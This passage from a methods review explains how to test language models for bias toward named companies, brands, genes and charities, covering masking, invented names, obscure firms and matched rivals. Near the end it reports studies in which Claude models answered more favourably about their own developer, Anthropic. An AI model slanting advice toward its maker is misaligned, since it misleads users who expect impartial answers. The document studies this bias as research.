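Placeholders can also leave the original entity identifiable. One of Glasserman and Lin's edited headlines reads "'Halo Infinite' delayed, will not debut with new Blahblahblah", and anyone who knows the game can still connect it to Microsoft. When Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to name the firm behind each anonymised transcript, it succeeded in 67% of cases after the program's replacements and in 9% after the rounds of masking and paraphrasing.

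In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), commercial models had to pick which of four companies masked news was about. They were right 62% to 74% of the time, and an open model, Laya, was right 32% of the time. A guess based only on how much news each company gets would be right 28% of the time. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) cites work by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu in which models often reproduced past economic figures almost exactly. Neither masking nor an instruction to respect the historical date prevented this.

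If a model recognises the company behind the placeholder, the company's reputation partly affects the control result too. Subtracting that result removes part of the name's effect, so the estimate understates it. The tester can check for this by giving the model the masked prompt and asking which company it describes.

Better masking did not appear to remove more information from the transcripts. The two methods differed greatly in how many firms they hid, but their scores predicted downgrades about equally well.

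### Ranking coded genes and shares

When a table lists many entities, a tester can replace each name with its own code and see how the model's ranking changes. In *Epistemic Blinding*, the analyst gives the model the coded table in one session and the same table with real names in another, then compares the two lists. The main experiment covered four cancers. For each one, Claude chose the 20 best drug targets from 100 candidate genes, using only the figures supplied.

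On average, about three of the top 20 genes (16%) changed between the coded and named lists. Both lists contained the same number of genes that approved drugs already target. The changes mostly favoured famous genes. In glioblastoma, a brain cancer, the well-known gene PTEN rose from 15th under its code to 3rd under its name. DPP8, a more obscure gene with the strongest signals of one kind in the table, fell from 3rd to 9th.

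The gene KRAS rose from 5th to 1st in the colorectal cancer ranking. When explaining why KRAS ranked first, Claude mentioned existing drugs against it, although the table contained nothing about them.

In the second experiment, Claude picked the 20 best-value shares from the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. Over five repetitions, an average of seven of the 20 picks (35%) changed when Claude saw the ticker symbols.

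Neither percentage isolates the effect of the names, because a model can change some of its picks between two runs of the same prompt, and the paper does not report how many. The gene experiment used a single run per condition. The share experiment used five, but each compared a coded list with a named one, so the stable overlap of 12 to 14 companies does not show how much the picks vary when the prompt stays the same. Running the coded table twice with different codes would have shown how much of the 16% or 35% to expect by chance.

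The direction of the changes is better evidence. Two health insurers, Elevance and Cigna, rose in four of the five runs when the model was given their tickers. Claude's remark about KRAS drugs is better evidence still, because it must have come from training. The effect also seems to depend on how clear the data are. The two lists shared 90% of their entries in leukaemia, where a few genes stood out in the data, and 75% in glioblastoma, where none did.

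Replacing a name with a code does not always hide the entity's identity. A gene with mutations in 42% of colorectal cancers is almost certainly KRAS, and a company's market value and sector can identify a very large company such as Apple. In the share experiment, the paper reduced this risk by scaling the figures within each sector. All the results come from one developer's model.

### Masking that raises the measured bias

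Testers sometimes mask names in the hope of making a model neutral. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI, On a Dial*, show that this can backfire. They gave five open models equal amounts of good and bad evidence about each of 427 companies and made them choose between buying and selling. Their bias score is

**π = (buys − sells) / (buys + sells)**

so a model that buys and sells equally often scores 0. The same figures are easier to read as the share of decisions to buy, which is (1 + π)/2:

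| Model | Buys with the name shown | Buys with the name masked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 79% | 70% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 81% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 55% | 51% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 50% | 65% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 49% | 83% |

Masking moved three of the models towards neutrality and two away from it. With the masked prompt as the control, names appear to raise Llama's share of buys by 31 points and lower Mistral's by 34, suggesting that Llama is biased towards large American companies and Mistral against them. But Mistral's answers were almost perfectly balanced when the prompt included the names, so its apparent bias comes entirely from its tendency to choose "buy" on the masked prompt.

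Masking may not be the cause, however, because the masked prompt also contained a new instruction to judge "based solely on the financial evidence". Park and colleagues tried another prompt that kept the names but told the model to act as a quantitative analyst with no preference for buying or selling. With that prompt, Mistral bought 75% of the time and Gemma 67%. An instruction to be impartial can thus shift these models about as much as the masked prompt did, and the experiment does not separate the effect of removing the name from the effect of adding the instruction.

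The masked prompts may also have revealed some companies' identities. The template hid the ticker and the name but kept the evidence, and one model's summary of the evidence on Boeing mentions the 737 MAX. A tester who uses a placeholder should keep the rest of the prompt unchanged and check that it does not identify the company.

### Screening invented names

Invented names avoid some of these problems. The prompt stays natural, and nothing in it announces that a name is missing. But the tester has to make sure that the name really is unknown. *Incumbent Advantage* describes a screening procedure for this:

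1. GPT-4o mini proposed 30 brand names for each of four skincare products: moisturiser, exfoliant, sunscreen and cleanser.
2. The researchers dropped names with more than 100 Google results.
3. They tested the remaining names on GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash, and dropped any that drew specific product knowledge from a model.

This left nine names for each product, 36 in all. The last step matters most because it tests the same models that later make the recommendations. The search step can miss small real businesses, which could easily have fewer than 100 results.

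The researchers also checked whether the real brands were well known by asking each model for its top five brands. In English, CeraVe, Paula's Choice and EltaMD appeared in every list for their products. In Chinese they appeared less often, and EltaMD was in at most 20% of the sunscreen lists.

### 670 wins out of 670

Each prompt in the main experiment listed one real brand and nine invented ones, all with the same ingredients, price, rating and number of reviews. The real brand won all 670 valid trials, in every model, both languages and all four product types. (Each product also had its own short description, which the paper calls neutral, so the brand was not quite the only difference.)

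A perfect record shows which way the models lean but not how strongly. If a model always picks the option it rates highest, the result is the same whether that option leads by a little or a lot. The 670 trials are also not independent, because they repeat a small set of prompts built around three real brands.

To measure the strength of the preference, the researchers paired a real brand with an invented one and improved the invented brand's figures. With equal ratings, the invented brand won 6% of the time. With the smallest advantage they tested, about a tenth of a star, it won 64%. By linear interpolation, an advantage of about 0.075 stars would make the two brands win equally often. A price discount of 7.3% or 1.6 times as many reviews had the same effect. When the invented brand was better in every respect, the real one won 3% of trials.

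These averages combine very different results across models. With the smallest rating advantage, the invented brand won 92% of the time in GPT-4o mini and 83% in Gemini, but only 22% in Claude. Even with larger rating advantages, its share in Claude levelled off at 42.5%, so none of the tested ratings produced an even split there.

### Liking the brand or avoiding strangers

The 670 wins could reflect a liking for famous brands or an avoidance of unknown names, and the threshold does not separate the two either. Suppose a model values each product by its rating, adds a bonus *b* for a brand it likes and subtracts a penalty *p* for a name it does not recognise. An invented rival with a rating advantage of *d* wins when

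***d* > *b* + *p***

The threshold of 0.075 stars is therefore an estimate of *b* + *p*. It would be the same whether the amount were all bonus, all penalty, or any mixture of the two.

*Incumbent Advantage* concedes in an appendix that the 670 wins cannot settle this objection, but offers two arguments against it from the later experiments. First, an invented brand needs only a small advantage to win, whereas it would need a large one if models refused to recommend unknown names. Second, the advantage it needs depends on the rival. In a follow-up with USB cables and batteries, an invented brand needed an advantage of about 0.13 stars to draw level with Anker but only 0.07 to draw level with Duracell. The paper argues that a general penalty for unknown names would not vary with the real brand.

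The low threshold rules out an outright refusal but not a small penalty, which would be enough to make the penalized product lose every trial in which the products are otherwise identical. The low threshold is also an average over three models, and Claude's threshold was not low.

The comparison between Anker and Duracell supports a weaker conclusion than the appendix draws. If the penalty is the same for cables and batteries, Anker's bonus is 0.06 stars larger than Duracell's, so the penalty can't explain all of Anker's lead. But the penalty could be as large as 0.07 stars, enough to explain all of Duracell's lead and just over half of Anker's. It may also differ between the two tests, because they used different products and different invented names. A tenth of a star may also matter more for batteries than for cables.

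Some of the paper's other results, which the appendix does not use, suggest that a brand can beat invented ones without being a favourite, and that a model recognising the brand may be enough. EltaMD hardly ever appeared when the models listed their favourite sunscreens in Chinese, yet it beat the invented brands in every Chinese trial.

Another experiment gave some invented brands a made-up clinical claim and left the real brand with a plain description. When one invented brand had the claim, the real brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to 20%. When all nine had it, the real brand's share was 94%. The paper's explanation is that the claim no longer distinguished any brand. But each of the nine invented brands had better evidence than the real brand, and the models still usually recommended the real one. This result is hard to reconcile with the appendix's conclusion that a model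 stops favoring the familiar name as soon as any sign of quality appears.

The experiments therefore show a preference for known brands over unknown ones, but modest differences in quality usually overcome it, at least in two of the three models. They don't show how much of this preference is a penalty for unfamiliar names. According to the paper, its design measures the total effect of a brand, and separating name frequency from associated knowledge is a task for later work. Adding a product with no brand name would have helped detect a penalty, since a model that avoids strange names should choose the unbranded product over the invented brand.

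### Other ways an invented name can mislead

Even a name that no model recognises has a sound, a spelling and often a meaning. The table lists the main problems, gives examples mostly from the names in *Incumbent Advantage*, and shows what the studies above measured.

| Problem | Example | Measured? |
|---|---|---|
| The name carries a meaning | "PureGlow Essence" flatters a moisturiser, while "DermalRay" is an odd choice for a sunscreen | In part: Glasserman and Lin got similar results with three nonsense strings, but did not compare meaningful names |
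| The name suggests a country or a sector | "ExfoTech Systems" sounds like an industrial supplier, and "GmbH" would suggest a German one | Not separately: *Incumbent Advantage* did not vary these cues |
| The name belongs to a real firm or product | "EnerCell", an invented battery brand | In part: the screening looks for such names, but nobody measured how a missed one changes the choices |
| The prompt looks like a test | Ten products with the same price, the same rating and exactly 5,000 reviews each | In part: Deußer and colleagues told a model that its text was anonymised and saw little change in accuracy, but did not test recommendations |
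| The model avoids unknown names | Nine invented brands against CeraVe | In part: the experiments measured the total gap, not the penalty |

A real name can easily end up among invented ones, as the battery brands show. RadioShack, an American electronics retailer, sold its own batteries as Enercell, one of the invented brand names. Another, "PowerCore Plus", is very close to PowerCore, a line of portable chargers from Anker. Neither name changed the result when the batteries had identical specifications, because Duracell won every valid trial of that kind. They could still have affected the paired trials, in which invented battery brands often won with slightly better figures. In a test that scores one company at a time, a real product's reputation could also affect the score of a control like this.

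The skincare names also resemble one another. They include PureGlow, PureCell, PureShield and PureTech, and BioRadiant appears twice, once as a cream and once as a wash. A language model generated all of them, and it seems to have reused the same few parts. If models are biased against this style of name, the bias will affect all nine such brands, and averaging over them will not remove it. The tester would then mistake a bias against this style of name for a bias against unknown brands in general.

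## Real but obscure firms, compared with invented ones

A tester can use real firms that the model has no information about instead of inventing names. Different people named these firms, so the names are less likely to share a style that happens to bias the model against them. The tester can also describe such a firm truthfully, for example by its country and number of employees, and the model is unlikely to have learned a bias for or against it.

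An obscure firm is not a better control than an invented one just because it exists. If the model learned nothing about the obscure firm in training, the two differ only in their names. If the model scores them very differently, either one of the names has associations that affect the score or the model learned more about the obscure firm than the tester thought.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, compared how four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters process obscure and invented names. The names included those of 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes. Brzezinka asked each model "Who is ...?" and measured how concentrated its internal activity was before it began to answer. A score of 1 means this measure separates two groups of names perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

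Famous and obscure athletes separated almost perfectly, at 0.97 to 1.00, but obscure and invented ones separated only at 0.70 to 0.82. Even these lower figures overstate the separation, because Brzezinka reported the best layer of each model. In a comparison of the same size, picking the best layer produced about 0.70 by chance in one case out of twenty. A classifier trained on the models' internal states did better, at 0.82 to 0.91, so those states do differ somewhat between obscure and invented names. The difference could come from the spelling of the invented names or from a faint familiarity with the real ones. An obscure real name still seems much closer to an invented name than to a famous one.

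### Finding firms the model does not know

A tester can start with a popularity ceiling, a limit on how well known a candidate may be. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) paired each famous person with up to four control names: one with the same first name, one with the same surname, one with a single letter changed, and one unrelated name matched on region and gender. It excluded any name shared by a person with ten or more Wikidata sitelinks, which are links to pages about that person on Wikipedia and its sister sites. A person with pages in nine languages would still pass, so a test that requires real obscurity needs a lower ceiling.

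A ceiling of this kind works better for some models than for others. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, sorted 1,200 Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians into ten bands by Wikipedia page views. In Bielik 11B, a Polish model, the internal signal of familiarity rose with page views (rank correlation 0.57). In Qwen3 14B and Gemma 4 12B, which are not specifically Polish, the correlation was about 0.1.

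The answers showed the same contrast. Bielik 11B answered correctly 6% of the time in the least-viewed band and 68% in the most-viewed one, while Qwen3 14B reached just 16% in the most-viewed band. Someone Polish readers often look up could therefore be an obscure control for Qwen but not for Bielik.

For this reason, after applying the ceiling, the tester should also check what the model under test knows about each firm. A fluent answer doesn't prove that the model knows the firm. In the first of the two Polish studies, the models gave 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of whom were obscure or invented, and declined to answer only twice.

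The probe should also ask about the firm's products, since a model may recognize a product more reliably than the firm that makes it. Li and Shi found this in seven of the ten creator-creation pairs they compared. The tester also has to repeat the probe for each new model. Li and Shi estimate that recognition rates drift by roughly 10 to 30 percentage points a year as newer models replace older ones, so a firm that passes the probe now may fail it next year.

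### One product page under five signatures

Monaco, Lenti and Pierri compared real and invented controls directly in *The Popular Get More Popular*. They used 24 questions an Italian shopper might ask, such as which running shoes or car insurance to choose, with six each on insurance, travel, sport, and fashion and beauty. For each question, they collected product pages from the official sites of five brands. They then gave a model the question and the five pages, with web search turned off, and had it answer the question and rank the pages from first to fifth.

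One of the five pages was the target. It was the page whose average rank in a trial run had been closest to third, so that it had room to move both up and down. Monaco and colleagues replaced every name on it, including the web address, with a placeholder, and then filled the placeholders in five ways:

- the true brand with its real product name
- the true brand with an invented product name
- a better-known real brand with the same invented product name
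- a less-known real brand with the same invented product name
- an invented brand with the same invented product name

The rest of the target page and the other four pages stayed the same word for word. In the question about running shoes, the true brand was ASICS, the better-known one was Nike, the less-known one was Mizuno, and the invented one was "Kervino".

The target page also came in four wordings, the original and three rewrites with the same facts. The models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Perplexity Sonar and DeepSeek V3.2) ranked the pages for each version in ten different orders, twice per order, for a total of 24 × 5 × 4 × 20 × 4 = 38,400 rankings. For 15 of the questions, both of the other real brands sold a similar product with its own name. Monaco and colleagues added versions with those product names, which produced another 9,600 rankings.

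Balancing the page orders was worthwhile because order affected the target's rank about as much as most names did. The target ranked 3.27 on average when it came first in the order and 3.54 when it came last. Rewriting the page changed its rank by only 0.02 positions.

### How far the control moves the estimate

The target page ranked 3.21 on average with its true brand and product names, and 3.65 when both were invented. The advantage of 0.44 positions comes from changing two names at once. Inventing only the product name cost the page 0.14 positions, and changing the brand as well cost the rest:

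**0.44 = 0.14 (product name) + 0.30 (brand name)**

To compare controls, it is best to keep the product name invented throughout, so that only the brand changes:

| Control brand | True brand's advantage, in positions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Better-known real brand | 0.06 | −0.04 to 0.15 |
| Less-known real brand | 0.11 | −0.06 to 0.29 |
| Invented brand | 0.30 | 0.13 to 0.51 |

With the invented brand as the control, a tester would report a clear advantage of 0.30 positions for the true brand. With the less-known real brand as the control, the advantage would be 0.11 positions and could be due to chance. The difference of 0.19 positions is the gap between the two controls.

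The 0.19, 0.44 and 0.14 are statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The 0.30 is also significant, but Monaco and colleagues treated it as exploratory and did not correct it. The two other real brands differed by only 0.05 positions, well within what chance could produce.

Subtracting the published averages for each model gives the same comparison model by model:

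| Model | Advantage over the invented brand | Advantage over the less-known brand | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.12 | −0.04 | 0.16 |
| Gemini | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| GPT | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Perplexity | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.23 |

The change of control matters by a similar amount in all four. In DeepSeek it accounts for the whole of the true brand's advantage.

### Mismatched and recognisable pages

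If a page about an ASICS shoe carries Nike's name, it may conflict with what a model has learned about Nike's shoes. Monaco and colleagues estimated the effect of this mismatch as the average drop under the two other real brands, which was 0.08 positions and not significant. An invented brand has no known products for the page to contradict, so any mismatch would lower only the real controls' scores. This would make the 0.06 and 0.11 in the table too large and the 0.19 too small.

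The extra rankings reduce the problem by giving each real brand one of its own product names. In those 15 questions, the better-known brand ranked 0.27 positions above the invented one, and the less-known brand ranked 0.29 above it. These figures are higher partly because the product name was also real.

The text of a page can also reveal its true brand. When Monaco and colleagues masked all the names and asked the models whose page it was, the models answered correctly 38% of the time. They always identified two pages from The Ordinary, a skincare brand, but never answered four of the questions correctly. Gemini was right 65% of the time and DeepSeek 14%.

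This probably overstates how often recognition affected the rankings, because the question prompts the model to guess and the ranking task does not. No ranking answer mentioned the original brand when the page carried another one. The true brand's advantage was also almost unrelated to how recognisable its page was (rank correlation 0.10). However, an invented product name lowered the ranking by 0.24 positions on the 13 more recognisable pages and by 0.03 on the other 11, perhaps because the model noticed that the product name was wrong on pages it recognised.

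### The less-known brands were not obscure

The experiment is seriously limited as a guide to choosing controls because at least one of the models must already have known each less-known brand. Each was the least-searched brand that models had themselves named when answering the same question earlier in the study. The less-known brands included Wilson for padel rackets, Neutrogena for eye cream and Zurich for boat insurance. On average, Italians searched for the target brand about 26 times as often as for the less-known one, but they searched for Kiehl's, the eye cream target, only about twice as often as for Neutrogena.

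The 0.19 gap is therefore mostly between brands that models know and brands they cannot know. The experiment does not show whether a truly obscure shoemaker would do as well as Mizuno or as badly as Kervino. The Polish results suggest that a result like Kervino's is more likely, since obscure and invented names looked similar inside those models.

The results suggest that once a model knows a brand, extra fame does little to improve its ranking. The better-known brand had no clear lead over the less-known one. Search volume is an imperfect guide to how well known the models consider a brand. In ten of the 24 questions, they did not rate the "better-known" brand as better known than the target. In the other 14, its lead over the less-known brand was 0.15 positions, still not significant.

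An older study of financial news supports the same conclusion. In *Are LLMs Rational Investors?*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2024) put the names of 600 listed Chinese companies into the same news items, 200 each from the top, middle and bottom of the market by value. They converted amounts of money to proportions so that each item would suit both large and small firms. In all 23 models, the correlation between a company's score and its market value was below 0.1.

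Industry mattered more in some models. FinQwen, a model trained on financial text, consistently gave lower scores to steel companies and banks, so an obscure control from another industry could introduce its own bias. Zhou and colleagues did not check which companies the models knew.

Fame matters more when a model has to supply the brand names itself, because it can't recommend a firm it fails to recall, however highly it would rate the firm's product page. In another part of their study, Monaco and colleagues asked for recommendations without supplying any pages. The most-searched fifth of brands appeared 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand.

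### Labels on computer code

A small code-review experiment compared several other controls, using the names of AI models instead of firms. Three open models, Qwen3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, reviewed 63 pieces of Python code, each in a correct version and a version with a bug. The models chose whether to merge the code or test it first. In the main setup, testing took three minutes and merging a bug lost two hours.

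The prompts differed only in the label showing who had submitted the code. The label named a real AI model, a nonexistent one, "an external assistant", a model released after the reviewer's training data ended, or the reviewer itself, and some prompts had no label. The experimenter read the probability of merging directly from the reviewer's output, which removes the noise of repeated sampling.

In the knowledge probe, the reviewer reported whether it knew each AI model and tried ten times to name the model's developer. Naming the developer is a more reliable test than self-report, but it is still easy, since "Claude" in a model's name is enough to identify Anthropic as the developer.

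For Qwen, the experiment also repeated the test with the instructions in Polish and Chinese, keeping the code and the labels in English. The table shows the changes in its probability of merging, in percentage points:

| Language of the instructions | Invented name, compared with no label | Recognised models, compared with no label | Recognised models, compared with an invented name |
|---|---|---|---|
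| English | +7.7 | +10.0 | +2.3 |
| Polish | −2.1 | −1.0 | +1.1 |
| Chinese | −3.1 | +1.5 | +4.6 |

In English, most of the apparent preference for recognised models comes from having any label at all. An invented name had more than three-quarters of the effect of a recognised one. In Polish and Chinese, an invented name made Qwen slightly less likely to merge, so testers can't assume that an invented control has the same effect in every language.

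With gpt-oss, every family of names lowered the chance of merging. The largest drop, 20 points, came with "an external assistant", a label that has no reputation. A generic description can evidently be a worse control than a strange name, perhaps because "external" suggests that the code came from an outsider.

These results don't show a general penalty for unknown names. Qwen trusted code from its own developer's models less than code with invented labels, and Gemma ranked invented names above those of three real developers, including xAI. The experiment was small, though, and all three reviewers had reasoning turned off. The experimenter checked only ten of the 63 pieces of code by hand, and another AI model checked the rest.

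### Names newer than the training data

A firm founded after a model's training cutoff looks like an ideal control because it is real, has a natural name, and can't appear in the training data. Monaco and colleagues propose testing such brands next, to separate how models treat real newcomers from how they treat invented names.

The code-review experiment shows how this can go wrong. According to the experimenter, none of the reviewers' training data could have included AI models released in 2025 or 2026. Yet the name of one such model, Claude Opus 4.6, raised Qwen's probability of merging by 18.9 points in English, far more than the average recognised name did. Qwen presumably associated the name with earlier Claude models, though its training data may also have run later than the experimenter believed. A new firm with a famous parent or founder in its name would cause the same problem.

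A control firm also may not need to be recently founded. Li and Shi studied people listed among the many authors of large AI reports. Models trained after the reports came out still hardly recognised these people, and recognition of them rose less than recognition of comparison names. A model can therefore fail to recognise an entity even if text about it existed during the training period. An old firm that fails the knowledge probe may be as good a control as a new one, which stops being new when the next model comes out.

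### Missing and invented facts about small firms

Obscure firms cause trouble in a test when the model tries to recall facts about them. Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, asked models for the annual revenue of 17,621 companies listed in the United States, 197,011 questions in all. They counted a figure within 10% of the truth as correct and any other figure as a hallucination. The table converts their regression coefficients into odds ratios for a company with ten times the market value:

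| Model | Odds of a correct figure | Odds of a wrong figure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | × 2.9 | × 1.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | × 2.7 | × 1.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | × 3.6 | × 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | × 2.5 | × 1.1 |

Models made up fewer figures about small firms than about large ones here, and more often gave no figure at all. But correct answers rose faster with firm size than wrong ones did, so the figures they did give for small firms were probably less reliable.

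The Polish models, by contrast, almost always answered, even about people they had no information on, and the meaning of their answers varied much more between attempts for obscure athletes than for famous ones. A model rating an obscure supplier could similarly invent a different history for it each time and base its rating on that history. In that case, the tester needs more samples for the control than for the target, and should read some of the explanations to check for made-up facts.

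Shah and colleagues also tested recommendations by having GPT-4o state the past revenues of 2,751 companies, forecast the next figure, and then choose between "buy", "sell" and "do not have enough knowledge". Shah and colleagues describe the analysis as the same logistic regression as before, but the three intercepts add up to about 1 and the three slopes to about 0, which makes sense only if the coefficients are changes in probability. On that reading, a company ten times as large was 7.5 percentage points more likely to get a "buy" and 6.5 points less likely to get a "do not have enough knowledge", while its chance of getting a "sell" hardly changed.

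Scoring only the "buy" and "sell" answers would hide most of this difference. The result does not prove a bias against small firms, because the larger ones may have been better investments and the model was relying on revenue figures it had recalled itself.

### Local and foreign names

Most firms that a model doesn't recognize are small, and many operate in only one country. If the target is a global company, an obscure control may differ from it in nationality and reach as well as in fame.

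*Global is Good, Local is Bad?* (Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim, 2024) tested four models on sentences about brands from 15 countries. The models completed each sentence by choosing a positive, negative or neutral word, and they chose negative words more often for local brands. But the prompts labelled the brands, as in "Nike (a global brand)" or "Jmofs (a local brand in Nigeria)", so the models may have reacted to the labels.

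Kamruzzaman and colleagues repeated the test with the words "global brand" and "local brand" in place of brand names. In GPT-4o, the correlation between brand type and the kind of word rose from 0.14 with names to 0.39 without them. It also rose in two of the other three models. The idea of a local brand was evidently enough to produce the effect without an unfamiliar name. A tester who describes an obscure control as "a local supplier" could introduce the same bias.

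The preference can also reverse. When a user named their own country and asked for either a global or a local brand at the same price, GPT-4o recommended the local one 75% of the time, compared with 85% for Llama 3, 76% for Mistral and only 23% for Gemma. The choice also varied by product. GPT-4o always chose local brands for drinks but chose global ones for electronics 98% of the time.

*Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) reports that AI assistants recommend American entities disproportionately often, though the Chinese model DeepSeek does so less. In *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026), global suppliers dominated a model's answers to questions in English, but the same model named a local supplier in every run when asked in the local language. An obscure German supplier could therefore look penalised in an English prompt and favoured in a German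 one. Choosing controls from the target's own country reduces this problem, and running the prompt in both languages shows how much remains.

### When a small firm deserves a lower score

A lower score for an obscure real firm may also be justified. If the model infers from the unfamiliar name that the firm is small and therefore a riskier supplier, it will often be right. An invented firm has no actual size or risk against which to check that inference, although the inference might still be reasonable.

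The rankings by Monaco and colleagues offer weak evidence of such caution. The gap between the less-known real brand and the invented one was largest in insurance, at 0.32 positions, and smallest in fashion and beauty, at 0.11. A buyer has more reason to care whether an unknown insurer will pay a claim in five years than whether an unknown perfume maker will still exist. Each figure rests on only six questions, so the difference may be due to chance.

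With an obscure real firm, the tester can state the firm's true age, size and finances in the prompt and see whether the gap to the target shrinks. If it does, the model was probably inferring those facts from the name.

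## Matched real entities and crossed designs

To check whether a model favours one firm, a tester needs a control, usually a rival firm, that the model has as much information about.

### What to match on

The rival should resemble the target in anything else that could move the score, above all fame, size, sector, country and recent news.

Fame is the easiest to check, because the tester can run the same knowledge probe on both firms. The firms probably don't have to be closely matched in fame, since the better-known and less-known brands in the product-page experiment ranked almost equally. Size matters because a customer has good reason to prefer a supplier that can survive a bad year.

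A company's sector and country can shift its scores even when the text gives no reason for them to. Elbouanani and colleagues had sixteen open models classify sentences about 1,200 companies, and scored each company by how far its labels were above or below the average company's. Western companies averaged 0.045 and companies from the Global South averaged −0.023. Retailers averaged 0.054, while pharmaceutical, property and defence firms averaged −0.044.

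The effect of a sector also depends on the question. Financial firms scored 0.103 on product quality but −0.139 on breaches of regulations, while agricultural firms scored −0.079 on quality and 0.101 on breaches. If a tester used a farming company as the control for a bank, these sector effects alone would produce an apparent bias of 0.24 against the bank in a question about compliance and 0.18 in its favour in a question about quality.

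Recent news is the hardest attribute to match. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, collected two years of news items about AI companies and had a model score each item from 0 to 10 for how much it could harm the company's reputation. The average score was 6.0 for xAI, 5.0 for Meta, 2.9 for Anthropic and 1.5 for Alibaba. Although these firms share a sector, and several share a country, a model that rates Anthropic above xAI may only be reflecting the difference in their news coverage.

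Every added variable also shrinks the pool. The list of 1,200 companies has 20 for each combination of six regions and ten sectors, and on average only three or four of those 20 are state-owned. A firm like Microsoft may have no close match, so the tester has to decide which differences matter least for the question and report them. A tester can also match on too much. If the tester picks a rival that the model describes just as warmly as the target, the match removes the favouritism the test was meant to find.

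### Favour for one firm or dislike of the other

Even a perfect match has a flaw. If the target scores 0.5 above its rival, the model may favour the target or dislike the rival, and the subtraction gives 0.5 either way. More rivals and a version without a name can help to separate the two. In these invented results, the gap between the target and rival A is the same in both rows:

| | Target | Rival A | Rival B | Rival C | No name |
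|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model favours the target | 7.4 | 6.9 | 6.8 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| Model dislikes rival A | 7.4 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 7.5 | 7.4 |

In the first row, the target's score differs from all the others, and in the second row, rival A's does. The no-name score agrees with the rivals' scores here, but it should not be the only evidence, because removing a name can shift a model's answers in either direction for other reasons.

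Betley and colleagues tested language models for preferences between charities. A user asks for an estimate, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and says that, because of a bet with a friend, they will donate to one charity if the estimate exceeds a threshold and to another if it doesn't. A model with no preference should give the same estimates when the charities are swapped. Only two of the five pairs produced a bias, and only in Claude models, which favoured Doctors Without Borders over Greenpeace and UNICEF over the Red Cross. Closely matched pairs such as the Nature Conservancy and WWF showed no bias, but each model gave only 180 answers per pair, so the test could have missed a small preference.

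The result for UNICEF could mean that Claude likes UNICEF or that it dislikes the Red Cross. In another version, the alternative to a UNICEF donation was no donation, and Claude's estimates again leaned towards UNICEF, so liking UNICEF is at least part of the explanation. Betley and colleagues did not compare a Red Cross donation with no donation, which would have shown whether Claude only likes the Red Cross less than UNICEF or avoids it.

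### Six companies in one question

Their tests of AI companies use more rivals. In the question about the AI bubble, the user considers investing in Anthropic, Meta, Google, DeepSeek, OpenAI or xAI. A second question quotes a post by Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, who argues that these models will not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most tasks. The post tags one of the six companies, and the user asks how likely it is that any company will reach AGI with language models by 2035.

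Betley and colleagues wrote three wordings of each question and collected 1,000 answers per model for every wording and company, as well as for a version with no company. They compared the answers for the model's own maker with the average for the other five companies. In the table, a positive figure means the answers were more favourable for the maker, with a lower probability that the bubble pops or a higher probability of AGI. The brackets show the lowest and highest results among the three wordings, and all figures are in percentage points.

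| Model | Maker | AI bubble | AGI post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 3.2 (1.1 to 4.9) | 2.8 (1.3 to 4.5) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 6.5 (5.0 to 8.1) | 3.2 (1.4 to 6.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 2.3 (0.1 to 3.7) | 0.8 (−0.3 to 2.4) |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | −0.1 (−1.0 to 0.7) | −0.2 (−1.2 to 1.0) |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 0.1 (−0.6 to 0.7) | −0.3 (−1.0 to 0.3) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | −1.2 (−1.7 to −0.5) | −3.9 (−9.7 to 0.4) |

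The Claude models favoured Anthropic, the GPT models were neutral on average, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. Gemini marked Google down by almost ten points on the casual version of the AGI post but showed no clear effect on the formal one, so a tester who used only one version would have reached a different conclusion depending on which they chose.

Averaging over five rivals makes it unlikely that dislike of one of them explains Claude's results. If Opus 4.7 treated every rival except xAI the same as Anthropic, it would have to give xAI a probability 32.5 points higher to raise the five-company average by 6.5 points. It could still dislike all five a little, and a test with only these six companies would not distinguish that from favouring Anthropic.

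In the bubble question, the version without a company also drops the sentence about investing, so it differs from the others in more than the name. A user who plans to invest may get a more cautious answer than one who is just curious. Using "I consider investing in an AI company" would have isolated the effect of the name. The AGI post has a better baseline because its version without a company leaves out only the tag.

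Some models also treated the bubble question as being about whether the company was a good investment, which would make its finances relevant. Gemini's reasoning sometimes discussed Google's computing power and the threat to its advertising income, and such answers could account for most of Gemini's lean against Google. The AGI post mostly avoids this problem because its question is explicitly about any company, so the tag should make no difference.

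### Swapping employer and offer

Some prompts need two companies. In another test by Betley and colleagues, the user does interesting work at one company and has an offer from another, where the pay is better and they would lead a small team, but the work is duller. The user asks for research papers, with short summaries, on how much interesting work matters. A second model scored each summary from 0 (an argument for staying) to 100 (an argument for leaving).

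Four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) make six pairs, or twelve once each company in a pair has been both the employer and the one making the offer. The swap is useful because a model may tend to recommend staying or leaving whatever the companies are. Call that tendency *m*, and let *a* and *b* stand for how attractive the model finds companies A and B:

**score for leaving A to join B = m + b − a**

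**score for leaving B to join A = m + a − b**

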